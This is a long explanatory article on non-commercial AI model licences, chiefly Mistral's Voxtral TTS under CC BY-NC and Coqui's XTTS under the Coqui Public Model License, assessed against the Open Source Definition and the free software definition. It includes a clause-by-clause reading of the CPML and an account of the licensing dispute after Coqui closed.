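# Non-commercial and restrictive AI model licences, the definitions of open source, and the charge of open-washing

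## Model weights, licences and the definitions of open source and free software

Companies that build artificial intelligence models often let anyone download a model but restrict its use through a licence, which may forbid commercial use or bar purposes such as surveillance. Under free software and open source, two closely related traditions of sharing computer programs, anyone who receives a program may run it for any purpose, change it, pass it on and sell it. Developers and journalists nevertheless describe many restricted models as open, a practice critics call open-washing.

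Voxtral TTS, which the French company Mistral released in March 2026, has open weights but is not open source under the definition that most of the software industry uses. The model turns text into speech and can copy a voice from about three seconds of audio. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and its page there, Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, showed 86,736 downloads in one month. On that page, Mistral recommends the model for call centres, banking, and sales and marketing, but releases it under CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard licence that allows only non-commercial use. A call centre could run the model on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the licence doesn't allow it to answer customers' calls that way. Businesses have to use Mistral's own servers, at $0.016 per 1,000 characters according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral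 Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. On launch day, SiliconANGLE nevertheless wrote in *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) that a release with open weights "means that it's an open-source model".

### What a model release contains

A model's weights are the numbers that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs are close enough to the examples it sees. Voxtral TTS has about four billion weights. Running a model also requires inference code, the program that loads the weights and uses them to compute an output from an input. With the weights and inference code, anyone can use the model and can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new examples. Rebuilding Voxtral TTS from scratch, or finding out which recordings shaped its voice, also requires the training code and training data.

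Developers often release some of these parts and keep the others. According to the *FLUX* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a database of what developers disclose, users can get the weights of Black Forest Labs' image model FLUX.2-dev through a gated page on Hugging Face. The index found no list of data sources, and the licence is non-commercial. ScanCode LicenseDB's *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* reproduces the terms for an earlier model in the series, which cover the weights, parameters and inference code for "non-commercial and non-production use". The start-up Coqui released its speech model XTTS-v2 in 2023 under a non-commercial licence it wrote itself. The model's *XTTS-v2* repository contains 2.09 gigabytes of files, including the four-kilobyte licence.

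### What a licence does

A licence is permission from a rights holder. Copyright gives the author of a work control over copying, changing and distributing it. The GNU Project's *Categories of Free and Nonfree Software* notes that in most countries copyright arises automatically as soon as the work is written down. A program without a licence is therefore the least free kind, because only its author may distribute it. Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system from thousands of programs, excludes such software even from its archive for non-free works, according to its *License information*.

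The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *The Open Source Definition as Copyleft Regulation*, describes a copyright licence as a list of things the recipient may do. Doing anything else that copyright covers is infringement, unless a legal exception such as fair use allows it. It is doubtful whether copyright covers model weights at all, which affects what a developer could win in court but not what the terms permit.

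Open source licences are either permissive or copyleft. Permissive licences, such as the MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 licences, let the recipient do nearly anything with the code, including building it into a closed product. Mistral used Apache 2.0 for its earlier Voxtral models, and Google and Meta both switched to it in 2026, Interconnects reports. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), grant the same freedoms but require anyone who distributes a changed version to offer it under the same licence, with its source code. Since most copyleft conditions apply only when someone distributes a copy, a company that runs changed software on its own servers usually doesn't have to share the source code. The Affero GPL, a variant, requires the company to offer it to people who use the changed software over a network.

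The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, dislikes "permissive" as the opposite of copyleft and insists in its FAQ that all open source licences are permissive. By this it means that users must be able to meet any conditions in the licence without asking the rights owner or anyone else for further permission. Someone can sell software under the GPL by publishing the source, but no such condition allows them to sell speech from Voxtral TTS, so they must negotiate a deal.

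Source-available licences let anyone read the code, and often change it, but withhold some of the freedoms that open source grants. BSSw's *Is your open-source code being used for good or evil?*, a guide for scientific programmers, gives the Server Side Public License, the Elastic License 2.0 and the Business Source License as examples, and adds that people often confuse them with open source because the code is visible. Non-commercial model licences do the same with weights. The G7's typology of May 2026 calls such models "weights available" and reserves "open weights" for models whose licence meets the definition of open source, though Mistral calls Voxtral TTS "open-weights" despite its non-commercial licence. The GNU Project once used "semifree" for software that people could modify and redistribute non-commercially, but it dropped the term and now classes all such software as proprietary.

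### The four freedoms

Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985 to promote software that its users control. The Foundation's definition, the older of the two that matter here, stands on the website of its GNU operating system project. A program is free software, under the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, if its users have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
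- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of their own changed versions, which again requires the source code.

Around 1990 there were three software freedoms, numbered from 1. The drafters later realised that the freedom to run the program was more basic than these and needed stating, so they put it first, as freedom 0.

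"Free" here refers to liberty. A seller may charge any price for a copy of a free program but cannot stop the buyer from giving copies away. Non-commercial terms do the reverse, charging nothing but restricting use. The Foundation explicitly rejects them, requiring that a free program be available for commercial use, development and distribution. It says that denying some of the freedoms to some users, or charging for them, "is tantamount to not granting the freedoms in question". Freedom 0 extends to any kind of person or organisation and any kind of job, and the user's purpose is the one that counts. The Foundation regards every way of falling short as equally unethical, a judgement that many users of open source software would not share.

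Two further points in the Foundation's definition matter more for models than they usually do for programs. The freedoms must be irrevocable as long as the user does nothing wrong, so a licence is not free if the developer can withdraw it or add terms later. The Foundation is also wary of licences that rest on contract. Copyright limits what a licensor can demand, whereas parties to a contract can agree to almost anything, and the Foundation expects to find most unusual contractual restrictions nonfree. A model developer who doubts that copyright protects weights has good reason to use a contract, and so tends to choose the kind of licence the Foundation distrusts most.

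The Free Software Foundation defines source code as the preferred form of the program for making changes in. For an ordinary program that is the code the programmer writes, but for a model it could mean the weights, which people fine-tune directly, or the data and code needed to retrain it. The four freedoms do not settle which of these counts as source code, and this is partly why the Open Source Initiative wrote a separate Open Source AI Definition in 2024.

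### From Debian's guidelines to the Open Source Definition

The Open Source Definition began as the rulebook of a single project. The programmer Bruce Perens drafted guidelines for deciding which programs Debian could include, and the project's developers refined them by email through most of June 1997 and voted them into policy. Perens tells the story in a note at the end of an early copy of *The Open Source Definition*. In February 1998 the founders of the new open source movement took the text over, revised it a little and removed the references to Debian. The current version, 1.9, dates from 2007. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) prints it with an official reason for nearly every criterion. In brief, the ten are:

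1. Free redistribution: anyone may sell the software or give it away as part of a larger collection, and owes no royalty for the sale.
2. Source code: the program comes with its source, in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it.
3. Derived works: recipients may change the software and distribute the result under the same terms.
4. Integrity of the author's source code: the author may insist that changes travel as separate patches, or under another name, provided people may distribute what they build from the changed code.
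5. No discrimination against persons or groups.
6. No discrimination against fields of endeavour.
7. Distribution of the licence: the rights reach everyone who gets a copy, with nothing further to sign.
8. No tie to a product: the rights survive when someone takes the program out of the collection it came in.
9. No restrictions on other software that travels with it.
10. Technological neutrality: no term may depend on a particular technology or interface, such as a button to click before downloading.

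A licence has to meet all ten criteria of the Open Source Definition. In a commentary about a year after the definition's launch, Perens warned that it was not enough to apply only some of them, or to apply them only some of the time.

### Criteria 1, 5 and 6

Restrictive model licences usually fail at least one of three criteria in the Open Source Definition: free redistribution, no discrimination against persons or groups, and no discrimination against fields of endeavour. Some licences that look similar get different results because of the exact wording of these criteria.

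Under Criterion 1, no licence may stop anybody from selling the software "as a component of an aggregate software distribution" or require a royalty or other fee for such a sale. Perens (1999) explains in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* that the phrase about aggregates was there to accommodate a loophole in the Artistic License, written for the Perl programming language. He said a later version of the Definition might drop the phrase, but no later version did. Read literally, the criterion would let a licence forbid selling the program alone while allowing its sale in a bundle. A non-commercial licence forbids both, so it still fails the criterion. The Initiative justifies the rule by arguing that if licensors could charge, they would throw away long-term gains for short-term ones, and people who now cooperate would come under pressure to defect.

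Under criterion 5, the licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". Perens illustrates this with a licence from the University of California, Berkeley, that barred the police of South Africa from using a program for designing electronics. He calls the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but notes that the clause still bound everyone who had built on the code after apartheid ended. Similarly, a licence may include a reminder that users must obey export controls, but it may not make those controls part of its own terms, since that would extend one country's law to people who live outside it.

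The criterion allows a licence to give some people extra rights, provided everyone gets the full set of freedoms. According to Debian's *DFSG and Software License FAQ (Draft)*, which interprets the guidelines from which the definition is derived, the project accepts a licence that gives schoolteachers an extra right but would reject one that gave any group less than the full set. A developer can therefore offer the same code to everyone under the GPL, sell a more generous licence to those who want one (dual licensing), and still call the GPL version open source. A non-commercial licence paired with a paid one does not meet the criterion, because businesses get less than the full set until they pay.

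Criterion 6 is enough to decide the Voxtral case. A licence may not restrict use of the program in a "specific field of endeavor", and the criterion's first example is use in a business. The Initiative says the main aim is to prohibit "license traps that prevent open source from being used commercially". Perens gives a more political explanation, that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion organisation must be equally able to use the software because political arguments like theirs belong in Congress.

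Critics have long noted that copyleft also looks like discrimination, since it shuts out companies whose field of endeavour is closed software. Debian answers that the GPL gives those companies the same rights as everybody else, and that the extra right they want, to sell closed versions, is one nobody has. Lawyers usually answer that copyleft imposes a "condition" where a non-commercial clause imposes a "restriction". Mitchell finds this much weaker, because both reduce the permission the licence grants and breaking either is infringement. Mitchell's own reading starts from the examples of business, genetic research and soldiering. People can use either open or closed software in these activities, and criterion 6 protects the activities. Keeping the software itself closed is a different kind of choice, which a licence may penalise. On this reading, a copyleft duty that arose only when someone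 charged for a network service would fail, because it would single out business.

The distinction is clear in ordinary cases but less clear in borderline ones. BSSw lists the Server Side Public License, which requires a company that offers the software as a service to publish the code of the whole service around it, among licences that fall short of open source. Mitchell, writing during the 2018 dispute over the licence, concluded that it conforms to the definition as written and that the community needed a better tool for judging strong copyleft. Nobody in that dispute thought a plain ban on commercial use might meet the definition.

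### Why non-commercial terms fall outside

Both organisations want businesses in the community. The Initiative wants commercial users "to join our community, not feel excluded from it". The Foundation wants free programs to replace proprietary ones, and argues that they cannot do so if businesses may not use them. It cites GNU Ada, a compiler that a company develops entirely under the GPL while selling support contracts, as proof that commercial development improves free software for everyone. Debian also wanted for-profit vendors to sell its system on disks, because in its early days that was the most reliable way to get it to people.

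The argument from participation is strongest for things that many people build together, such as an operating system. One company trains a model's weights at its own expense, so there is no large group of contributors who might leave. The work around the weights is more collective. The Voxtral page lists four fine-tuned versions by others and twelve quantised ones, which are compressed copies that run on smaller machines. Mistral also thanks the team behind vLLM-Omni, the serving software it recommends, for production-grade support. People who do such work on a non-commercial model cannot earn anything from the result, and neither can their users.

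A more practical reason is that restrictions accumulate when software is combined. Debian's draft FAQ, written when the system held over 10,000 packages, calculates that if the project made exceptions for one per cent of them, users would have to study 100 licences to learn what they were allowed to do. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman extends the point to the hundreds of components that a program links with or calls on without its user's knowledge. He concludes that "you could not count on" a system made of such parts "for any purpose", and thinks most users would go back to proprietary software.

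A non-commercial restriction on one component can extend to the whole work. Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind CC BY-NC, warns in its *NonCommercial interpretation* that a non-commercial song makes the whole music video non-commercial, and that nobody may remix non-commercial material with text from Wikipedia, whose licence requires derived works to carry the same terms. Mistral says Voxtral TTS "inherits the same license" as its reference voices, which come from datasets under CC BY-NC 4.0. By this account, a few voice recordings determined the terms for four billion weights, though Mistral may have had other reasons to be content with the result. If a firm combined a speech recogniser and a language model with a non-commercial speech generator to make a voice agent, the entire product would be non-commercial.

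Another argument, which comes more from people who work with licences than from the two definitions, is that it is hard to decide what "commercial" means. Under CC BY-NC, a use is non-commercial when it is "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Creative Commons stresses that this depends on the use and not on who the user is, so a company may use such a work for a non-commercial purpose, while a charity could break the licence by using it commercially. Creative Commons deliberately keeps the wording flexible and reports that there appear to be few actual conflicts over it.

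A survey that the organisation commissioned in 2008 and 2009 supports both sides. According to Creative Commons' *Defining Noncommercial report published* (2009), 87 per cent of creators and 85 per cent of users said the licence's definition was the same as their own or close to it. According to the summary in Creative Commons' *Defining Noncommercial* (2009), respondents agreed that uses which earn money or involve advertising are commercial, but the researchers found "more uncertainty than clarity" about most other specific uses. Users tended to rate a given use as more commercial than creators did, and this caution may be one reason why disputes are rare. The survey covered Americans' views on online content, long before anyone licensed a model this way, and models raise further questions. In *Commercial?*, a post on the page for FLUX.1 [dev], MichaelBarryUK asked how a model under a non-commercial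 licence could produce images that the same page cleared for commercial purposes. The user guessed that selling access to the model was prohibited but selling the images was allowed, and Black Forest Labs replied with a link to the licence.

Doubt about what a licence allows can deter users even when nobody sues. Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017), a defence of criterion 6, describes an employee who meets a subjective term in a licence and asks a manager, who asks a lawyer. The delay discourages use even if the answer is yes. On this account, open source works because permission comes in advance. Of the reasons for excluding non-commercial terms, this one carries over best to models, because it depends on how companies behave and hardly at all on what they are licensing.

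### The case for allowing them

The people who pay to develop programs and models object that the definitions leave them without a return. A developer can spend heavily on a program or model and give it away, only for a much larger company to sell it as a service. In *Open Source is defined by the OSI's Open Source Definition*, DeVault (2022) cites Elastic, which makes a widely used search engine, as a company that would like open source to be more commercially favourable to itself. DeVault considers this wish self-serving, but the asymmetry is real, because the firm with the most servers and customers is best placed to profit from free code.

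The Initiative replies that companies can earn money from open source in many ways, by selling services, warranties, customisation or the use of a trademark. It says the only incompatible strategies are those that depend on monopoly sales, or royalties. This answer works well for a company that writes software and sells expertise, but much less well for one whose product is the model, because hosting is the obvious service to sell and anyone with enough graphics cards can sell it too. Mistral accepted that competition with its earlier Voxtral models but doesn't face it with Voxtral TTS.

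Copyleft is the other standard reply. It lets businesses use the work but requires them to share their improvements, which discourages them from taking without contributing. This reply is also weaker for model weights. A company that hosts an unchanged model has no improvements to share, and even the Affero GPL would at most require it to offer customers files that anyone can already download. A developer who wants to stop large hosts from selling its model therefore needs a licence that does not meet the definitions, and it is hard to see how the definitions could allow such a licence without giving up criterion 6.

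Another objection is that people would share less without a non-commercial option. Gerard (2012) raised it in *Deprecating Creative Commons NC may not be a good idea*, when activists wanted Creative Commons to abolish its non-commercial licences. Gerard thinks the world would be better without the clause in the long run, but argues that demand for it is strong and that rules that suit software, science and education do not suit culture. TechnoLlama's *Does NC lock down content?*, a post defending the clause, likewise attributes much of the hostility to critics from the free software movement. The difference between culture and software has less force as an argument for models, most of which exist to do a job. The Foundation extends its arguments to all "works of practical use", which surely include a speech generator for call centres.

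The claim that people would share less is harder to dismiss, and it probably holds for some models. If a company that makes its money by selling access had to choose between full freedom and no release, it may well choose no release. But neither definition forces that choice, because a developer may publish weights on any terms it likes. The definitions only determine whether the release counts as open source or free software. Debian, for example, keeps software under non-commercial licences in its non-free archive, and its social contract supports the use of such works while stating that they are not part of the Debian system. The dispute is therefore over who may use the words "open source" and who benefits from the goodwill attached to them.

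### Who maintains the definitions

The Free Software Foundation keeps a list of licences it has assessed. It judges each licence by the spirit of its free software definition as well as the precise words, and revises the definition when it learns something from a new case. One recent revision explained more clearly why the four freedoms must apply to commercial activity.

The Open Source Initiative was founded in 1998, and its founders adopted the term "open source", which Christine Peterson had coined. They supported free software but preferred practical arguments for it to moral ones. The Initiative is a public charity, and members elect two thirds of its board, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Sponsor 2026* (2026). It reviews licences that people submit and publishes the ones it approves. Mitchell observes that it declines to approve many licences but never definitively rejects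 any. The Initiative maintains that its ten criteria and the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms lead to the same result in practice. The two bodies agree on non-commercial terms. The GNU Project knows of a few licences on which they differ, and calls the differences small.

Neither text has the force of law. Perens wrote that the Open Source Definition "was not intended to be a legal document", and Debian's FAQ says of the parent guidelines, "It is not a law". Their authority comes from people choosing to rely on them. Amazon Web Services is among the signatories of the Open Source Initiative's *Affirmation of the Open Source Definition*, which recognises the Initiative as the definition's steward and compares rival definitions to having more than one kilogram. Governments also refer to the definition, and the Initiative's *International Authority & Recognition* (2015) collects examples.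 The Australian Capital Territory went furthest of those listed. Its 2003 act on government procurement defines the Open Source Definition as the document of that name published by the Initiative, which gives the text legal effect, but only for the purposes of that act.

Everywhere else, the Open Source Initiative can defend its logo, which is a trademark, but it has little more than persuasion to protect the phrase "open source". Its answer to whether a developer may call a program open source without using an approved licence is "Please don't do that."

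## The Coqui Public Model License clause by clause

The Coqui Public Model License (CPML) has fewer than a thousand words, and Coqui wrote it with a lawyer who specialises in open source. The points where it falls short of the two definitions are therefore probably deliberate.

### Coqui and XTTS

Coqui's founders, Eren Gölge, Josh Meyer, Kelly Davis and Reuben Morais, had built speech software at Mozilla. They left after Mozilla stopped developing its speech recogniser, DeepSpeech, and started the company in 2021, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Conversational AI Startup Coqui Shuts Down*. They announced it as an open source venture in *A new in (speech tech) town* and said they wanted everyone to be able to "develop, use, and research speech synthesis without constraints". The company later raised $3.3 million.

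XTTS reads text aloud in a voice copied from a three-second recording, even in languages the recorded person never learned. Coqui launched the model on 14 September 2023 with 13 languages. According to the documentation, Coqui TTS's *XTTS*, version 2 has 17 languages, and the model is based on Tortoise, an earlier speech model. Tortoise has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which a Hugging Face user pointed out when asking Coqui to adopt the same one (mrfakename, in *License*). Coqui replied that it had no such plans and referred commercial users to its licensing address or its paid service. When version 2 came out, mrfakename asked whether Coqui would at least lift the restrictions on the old version, and Coqui gave the same reply word for word.

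Coqui released the licence with the model. In its launch announcement, *XTTS the Open, Foundation Speech Model*, the company called open model licensing "very broken" and said it had worked on a remedy with Heather Meeker, an expert on open source licences. It also invited enterprises to write in if they wanted other terms, so it offered dual licensing from the start. Two weeks later, a press release from Coqui (2023) described XTTS as "open-access".

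Coqui published the speech toolkit that runs XTTS under a different licence, the Mozilla Public License 2.0 (MPL 2.0). This open source licence permits commercial use and requires people who distribute changed files to share the source of those files. The split still confuses people, and one user asked in an online discussion whether the MPL covered XTTS itself. In December 2023 Coqui changed the toolkit's download prompt so that users had to confirm either that they had bought a commercial licence or that they accepted the CPML (Meyer 2023, *Print message for either commercial license or CPML*).

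### What a user may do

Anyone who wants permission under the CPML must first agree to its terms "as both strict obligations and conditions". Breaking an obligation is a breach of contract, while acting outside a condition can be copyright infringement, so on paper Coqui could have pursued either claim.

The copyright grant lets a user do anything with the model that would otherwise infringe the licensor's copyright, such as copying, changing or distributing it, "for any non-commercial purpose". A separate patent grant is also limited to non-commercial purposes and covers only use of the model "in the form provided by the licensor".

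That phrase misled at least one user. In the GitHub discussion *XTTS License After Shutdown* (fakerybakery, 2024), a participant called metal3d, who had fine-tuned XTTS on recordings of a single voice, suggested that the result was no longer in the form Coqui provided and so escaped the restrictions. But the phrase occurs only in the patent grant. The copyright grant is wide enough to cover fine-tuning, and the clause on notices expressly mentions modified models. Somebody who fine-tunes XTTS therefore has copyright permission but perhaps no patent licence for the new version. Falling outside the licence altogether would leave them with less permission than before, if the model is protected at all.

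Three headings follow, with examples of non-commercial purposes:

- Personal use covers research, experiment and testing for the benefit of public knowledge, along with private study, entertainment, hobbies, amateur pursuits and religious observance.
- Commercial entities may test and evaluate the model, and use it for non-commercial research and development.
- Charitable organisations may use it for charitable purposes, and for testing or evaluation.

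All of these uses qualify "only so far as you do not receive any direct or indirect payment" from the model or its output. Any such payment disqualifies the use, regardless of the amount or the user's intentions.

The licence also explicitly excludes two activities from non-commercial purposes. The first is using XTTS to train other models for commercial use, so a company cannot generate thousands of hours of XTTS speech, train its own model on them and sell that model. The second is "revenue-generating activity", including projects "directly funded by government grants". The first exclusion appears under the heading for companies and the second under the heading for charities, but Coqui worded both generally. They probably bind everyone, though a user could argue otherwise from their placement.

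A larger doubt is whether the list of non-commercial purposes is complete. Those purposes "include" the listed uses, which in ordinary drafting leaves room for others. But the CPML has no general definition of non-commercial, so a user whose purpose is not listed has no test for whether it qualifies. The second heading is also circular, because it permits companies "non-commercial research and development" as an example of what non-commercial means.

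### Output, notices and the end of the licence

Unlike most software licences, the CPML covers the model's outputs as well as the model itself. Its opening sentence limits both to non-commercial use, and its payment condition applies to both. Anyone who gives another person a copy of the model, or of a recording made with it, must make sure that person also gets the licence text or a link to it. Strictly, this includes a hobbyist who emails a friend a birthday message in a cloned voice.

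It is uncertain what the friend may then do, because the CPML's obligations take effect through agreement and the friend has agreed to nothing. The definition of "use" adds to the uncertainty, because it covers only acts with the model or output "requiring one of your licenses". If playing or selling a recording needs no permission under copyright or patent law, it isn't a "use" as defined, and a limit on use would not apply to it. Eight days after the launch, Riddiough (2023), in *Coqui XTTS and the Coqui Public Model License*, noted that the US Copyright Office does not typically protect works that AI generates without human authorship. Where nobody owns copyright in the audio, the output terms depend entirely on the contract with the person who ran the model.

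A user who breaks the terms keeps the licences only if, within 30 days of the first written notice, they comply fully and take practical steps to correct past violations. A later breach ends the licences at once. They also end immediately for anyone who claims in writing that XTTS infringes a patent. If the user's company makes the claim, the user loses only the patent licence, and only for work on the company's behalf.

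The licence unusually says "your licenses are void" if its disclaimer of liability is unenforceable where the user lives, so a law that protects users from such terms could take away their right to use the model. This is in tension with the disclaimer's opening words, "As far as the law allows", which a court would probably use to avoid that result.

### Five users

The licence clearly allows a hobbyist to clone a relative's voice to read bedtime stories. The hobbyist may also fine-tune the model and share the new version with the licence link attached. Tips for the stories would be payment arising from the output, so taking them would end the permission for that use. A participant in fakerybakery's thread had a similar problem when planning to host XTTS for a project's community. Supporters who gave money would have got higher usage limits, which the participant thought gave the service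 "some sort of commercial character after all".

A video maker with a small advertising income most clearly loses out under the licence. Another participant in the thread, SomeDevWeb, argued that a narrated YouTube video is private entertainment or a hobby so long as it earns nothing, and the wording supports this. Once the video earns any advertising money, its maker has received payment arising from the output. An unpaid video may also draw viewers to other videos that earn money, which could be indirect payment. If a channel starts carrying advertisements years after its owner made the recordings, the CPML has no rule on whether leaving the old videos online is a fresh use.

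A company evaluating XTTS may install it, measure its speed, compare it with rivals and play the results to its managers. It may not put the model into a product that customers pay for. Ordinary internal use is less clear. A firm that uses XTTS to narrate a safety video for its own staff is neither testing the model nor doing research, but it receives no payment for the video. It saves the cost of a voice actor, though a saving is not a payment in the usual sense. The firm needs a commercial licence if the list of permitted purposes is exhaustive, but it has a reasonable case that it doesn't if the list only gives examples.

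A charity that records free audiobooks for blind people and pays for them from general donations fits the third heading well. If a government department gives it a grant for the audiobook project, the recordings fall outside the licence, even though listeners pay nothing. Because the exclusion covers projects "directly" funded by grants, a grant towards the charity's rent would probably be harmless. Donations can also cause trouble if the charity raises them by advertising the recordings, because a donor's gift might then be an indirect payment.

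**A publicly funded university lab** has the weakest position of the five, which is surprising for a licence that favours research. The list includes neither universities nor public bodies. A researcher could rely on "personal use" for the benefit of public knowledge, but that heading doesn't easily fit a lab of twelve people. The charity heading helps only some universities, because in some countries they are state institutions. Under any heading, a project on a research council grant is "directly funded" by government and so excluded. A company may therefore use XTTS for non-commercial research it funds itself, while a university with a public grant may not use it for the same research. Work paid for from the university's general budget probably qualifies.

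### PolyForm Noncommercial and Creative Commons

The sentence on personal use comes almost word for word from an earlier licence, PolyForm Noncommercial, and Coqui's changes to it explain several of these results. Kyle Mitchell helped found the PolyForm Project, which drafts standard licences. In *PolyForm 1.0.0*, Mitchell (2019) wrote that musicians, artists and film-makers had long had standard non-commercial terms from Creative Commons, while programmers had none. The project released five software licences that week to fill such gaps.

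PolyForm Noncommercial is more open-ended than the CPML. SPDX's copy, *PolyForm Noncommercial License 1.0.0*, states that "any noncommercial purpose is a permitted purpose" and then gives examples. Mitchell's (2025) draft, *PolyForm Noncommercial 2.0.0 pre.1*, adds that the examples "do not rule out others". A similar line in the CPML would have partly settled the question of the company's safety video, though people could still disagree about whether the video was commercial.

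The two licences also have different rules about money. PolyForm permits personal uses "without any anticipated commercial application", so a person building a prototype for a planned start-up is outside that heading from the first day. Coqui replaced those words with the payment condition, which lets the same person experiment until money comes in. The CPML is much stricter for institutions. PolyForm's list covers schools, public research organisations, health and safety bodies, environmental groups and government institutions, and its permission holds "regardless of the source of funding", so the charity with a grant and the university lab would both be covered. Mitchell (2025), in *PolyForm Noncommercial 2.0.0 pre.2*, kept that list and reworded it to cover work on behalf of such organisations, which would help a contractor. The company does better under the CPML, which has a heading for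 commercial evaluation that PolyForm's list lacks.

The Creative Commons licence that Mistral chose for Voxtral TTS, CC BY-NC, does not list permitted or excluded uses. Its test is whether a use is primarily aimed at commercial advantage or payment. The video maker could argue that the videos are made mainly for pleasure even if they earn a little, an argument that the CPML rules out. The mention of commercial advantage counts against the firm with the safety video, which gains an advantage without being paid. A grant does not by itself make the university's research commercial.

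CC BY-NC covers the licensed work and adaptations of it, and has no term about what a model generates. Someone who receives a recording made with Voxtral TTS could therefore argue that the licence doesn't apply to the recording. Coqui tried to rule out that argument in the CPML. CC BY-NC is also irrevocable unless the user breaks it, a promise missing from the CPML, and it grants no patent rights. After a breach, the licence revives if the user fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it, so the user doesn't depend on a notice from the licensor.

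### The result under the two definitions

As long as no money is involved, the CPML gives users rights close to those under a permissive licence, so it meets most of the Open Source Definition's ten criteria. It isn't open source because it fails the other three.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free redistribution | Fails | Users may give copies away but not sell them, even inside a larger collection. |
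| 2. Source code | Unclear | Users get weights they can fine-tune, but not the training data. |
| 3. Derived works | Passes on its wording | Users may change the model and share the result under the same terms. |
| 4. Integrity of the source | Passes | Users may distribute changed versions freely, within the non-commercial limit. |
| 5. Persons or groups | Fails | Companies get a narrower list of uses than charities or individuals. |
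| 6. Fields of endeavour | Fails | Business use is out, and so are projects on government grants. |
| 7. Distribution of the licence | Probably passes | New recipients must agree to the terms but sign nothing with Coqui. |
| 8. No tie to a product | Passes | The rights do not depend on the toolkit or any other product. |
| 9. Other software | Passes on its wording | No term covers programs that merely travel with the model. |
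| 10. Technological neutrality | Passes | The toolkit's yes-or-no question is not part of the licence. |
| Freedom 0, to run | Fails | Users may run the model only for non-commercial purposes. |
| Freedom 1, to study and change | Fails | Commercial development is out. |
| Freedom 2, to redistribute | Fails | Commercial distribution is out. |
| Freedom 3, to share changed versions | Fails | The same limit applies to a fine-tuned model. |

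The failure on criterion 5 is the most open to dispute. A charity may use the model in its daily work, while a company may only test it and do research with it, so a user's rights depend on what kind of body the user is. Coqui could answer that it offers everybody the same document and that a company's employee may use XTTS at home like anyone else, but the company itself would still have fewer rights than the charity. CC BY-NC avoids at least this problem by restricting uses regardless of who the user is.

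The drafters of criterion 9 of the Open Source Definition had ordinary programs in mind, which makes it hard to apply to the licence's bar on training other models. The bar restricts software that somebody else builds, which the criterion seems meant to prevent, but its wording covers only software distributed alongside the licensed program. None of the ten criteria mentions a program's output either. The licence's limit on output still fails criterion 6, because a business that may not sell the speech the model generates cannot use the model in its field.

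The Free Software Foundation's test gives a harsher result because all four freedoms must extend to commercial use. A hobbyist can study, change and share XTTS, and so loses little in practice. Anyone who hopes to build on the hobbyist's work loses more, as Coqui's users found within four months of the launch.

### After Coqui closed

Coqui ended its paid web application and programming interface on 11 December 2023 and announced on 3 January 2024 that it was shutting down. Between those dates, according to a user called q5sys in the GitHub thread, the company heavily promoted one-year commercial licences on Twitter. The founders gave no specific reason for the shutdown, though Analytics India Magazine suggested funding and the difficulty of making money.

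The day after the announcement, fakerybakery asked Coqui to move XTTS to Apache 2.0 or the MIT licence. Gölge refused, adding that a change would "be unfair for people who paid for the license". A customer called platform-kit, who had recently bought a one-year licence and had spent money and working hours building XTTS into a product, disagreed. The customer said an abandoned model was worse for paying users than a free one that a community might maintain. The fairness argument was also bound to weaken as the paid licences expired. Someone pointed this out in January 2025, a year later, and the thread contains no reply from Gölge.

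fakerybakery also asked whether new customers could still buy a licence and who would own the rights. Gölge's answers were "most probably no" and "noone". On Hugging Face, lyangas, in *license for commerce*, reported that nobody replied at either of Coqui's addresses. Others who wanted to pay, among them faisalahmedsifat, in *Quote for commercial use*, met the same silence. The CPML had been half of a dual-licensing scheme, and with the paid half gone, a commercial user could no longer get permission at any price.

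It is uncertain what Coqui charged for a commercial licence. juang3d, in *Price for a commercial license for an app?*, was willing to pay every year but couldn't find out how much. Local AI Master's *Is XTTS v2 / Coqui TTS Free for Commercial Use?* (2026), on the website of a company that sells AI courses, gives a price of around $365 a year for companies with less than $1 million in revenue or funding. The article gives no source for the figure, and Coqui's launch announcement gave an email address instead of a price. The GitHub thread confirms that the licences lasted one year. According to a Coqui FAQ quoted in the thread, customers ran XTTS on their own machines and could keep selling an audiobook after the licence expired.

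Gölge's remark that no one would own the rights cannot be legally right. Copyright does not lapse when a company closes, as q5sys pointed out after speaking to an attorney, and only a deliberate act such as a dedication to the public domain would have freed the model. q5sys thought the rights would revert to whoever wrote the code. That is doubtful, because a dissolved company's assets normally go to its creditors and then its owners. In January 2025 the same user posted images suggesting that a company called Coqui in Berlin still had an active registration, but was not sure it was the same one. No public document has settled who holds the rights, and juang3d's question in *Is XTTS absolutely dead?* about who is now responsible for the licence has no reply. A company that uses XTTS commercially might never face a claim, or might one day face one from a creditor or a buyer of Coqui's assets.

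The MPL let anyone continue developing the toolkit, and the Swiss research institute Idiap hosts a fork, a separate copy that other developers maintain. The original package had its last release in December 2023, and Coqui TTS's *FAQ* tells users to install the fork instead. Idiap's *coqui-ai-TTS* has since added support for recent versions of the underlying software and a way to store cloned voices for reuse. One of the fork's maintainers, eginhard, said in the GitHub thread that XTTS is still under the CPML. A developer could use the open code to train a new model from scratch and sell it, but would need suitable recordings, and fakerybakery expected the training to be very expensive.

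## Other restrictions in model licences, tested against the definitions

The CPML prohibits paid use by anyone. Other developers let businesses use their models but exclude very large companies, companies based in a particular region, or companies that would sell access to the model itself. These terms violate different criteria of the Open Source Definition. A requirement to display the model's name, which Moonshot AI imposes only on large products, may not violate the definition.

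### Limits on revenue and users

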